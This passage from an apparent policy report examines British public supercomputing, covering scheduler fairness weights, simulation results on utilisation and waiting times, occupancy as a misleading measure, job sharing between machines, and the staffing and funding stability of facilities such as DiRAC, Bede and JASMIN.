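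How much weight a scheduler gives to light recent use is a question of fairness, though it may look like a technical setting. Suppose each job gets one point per hour of waiting, plus the weight multiplied by a score from 0 to 1 that is higher for users with less recent use. A heavy user with a score of 0.1 has waited 20 hours, and a newcomer with a score of 0.9 has waited 5. If the weight is 10, the heavy user goes first, by 21 points to 14. If it is 30, the newcomer goes first, by 32 to 23.

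Zachariadis and colleagues tested such choices by simulation. No British operator could release its job records on workable terms in time, so they used records from Anvil, a machine at Purdue University in the United States, and created busier artificial workloads from them. When few jobs were competing, the weights hardly mattered. Under heavy load, no setting was best on every measure. The setting tuned for the highest utilisation reached 91.4 per cent, with an average wait of about 1,060 minutes. Another lowered utilisation by half a percentage point and cut the average wait by more than 90 minutes.

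Simple scheduling rules did well once tuned. In one test, the average wait was 113 minutes when jobs ran in order of arrival and 81 minutes under a rule based on job size. A benchmark schedule that used advance information about every job had a slightly longer average wait of 84 minutes, partly because it had a slightly different goal. Operators can therefore improve a scheme cheaply by adjusting the software they already have.

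Utilisation can be a misleading measure of public computing schemes, because a busier machine can do less good. In one simulation, each of 500 jobs had a deadline and a score for scientific value. A schedule made with perfect foresight finished every job on time while keeping the machine only 61 per cent busy. Ordinary scheduling rules kept it 82 per cent busy but finished only about 340 jobs on time and preserved about two-thirds of the value. The deadlines and values were invented, so the size of the loss means little.

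Real utilisation figures can also overstate use, because they usually record occupancy, the share of chips that users have reserved, and a reserved chip may be idle. Researchers often ask for more time than they need, because the system stops jobs that overrun. Isambard-AI's 90 per cent may include some of these idle chips. People who rent chips leave them idle too, so occupancy is still a fair basis for comparing a public machine's cost with the market price.

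It is a poor basis for judging how much research the public gets for its money. The study estimates that a common standard for recording what jobs request and use would cost about £140,000, and an efficiency measure built on it about £50,000. Together they would cost less than a thousandth of what Britain spent on Isambard-AI.

Linking machines also requires rules for moving jobs between them. In a simulation of one quiet machine and one overloaded one, sending each job wherever it would finish soonest cut the average wait from 128 minutes to 4, but it also sent nearly 6,000 jobs from the quiet machine to the busy one. A rule that protected the receiving machine's own users reduced that number to about 1,700, with an average wait of 9 minutes. These are single runs on artificial data, and the study did not measure how much local users would suffer without the rule.

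### Staff, steady money and the right machine

DiRAC spends about £2 million of its £5.5 million annual operating budget on electricity, leaving about £3.5 million for staff and everything else. A scheme that budgets only for chips and power will not have enough people to run the machines. UKRI has avoided this with four new national machines that will share £76 million. The money covers the equipment and five years of expert service, up to 2031, according to ITPro's *Four national compute resources launched for cutting-edge science and research*.

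Expert help matters more as people with less computing experience start to use public computing systems. Zachariadis and colleagues found that early-career researchers, and those in fields such as biology and the social sciences, face the steepest barriers because they must learn to write commands and manage several accounts before they can run anything. Few historians have a colleague who can get a program running on 64 linked GPUs, yet Technopolis found that AI research had grown fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200 per cent in five years, probably from a low base.

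Short funding periods undo some of this work. Bede's funding ran out in July 2026, and six of its eight universities agreed to keep it running for one more year. Users from outside the group lost their allocation. The remaining universities gained larger shares, with Manchester's rising from an eighth to a sixth, but no one can plan a doctoral project around a machine funded for only one more year. The Edinburgh cancellation was a much larger example of the same problem. Published five-year commitments like UKRI's are harder for a new minister to drop quietly, although a determined one could still do so.

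Even a well-funded computer can be unsuited to the research people need to do. Most federal supercomputers in the United States do not suit cutting-edge AI, as Marketplace reported, although they serve physicists well. JASMIN, the British facility for environmental data, holds between 60 and 80 petabytes but is limited mainly by storage, so its climate scientists would probably gain more from extra disks than from another thousand GPUs.
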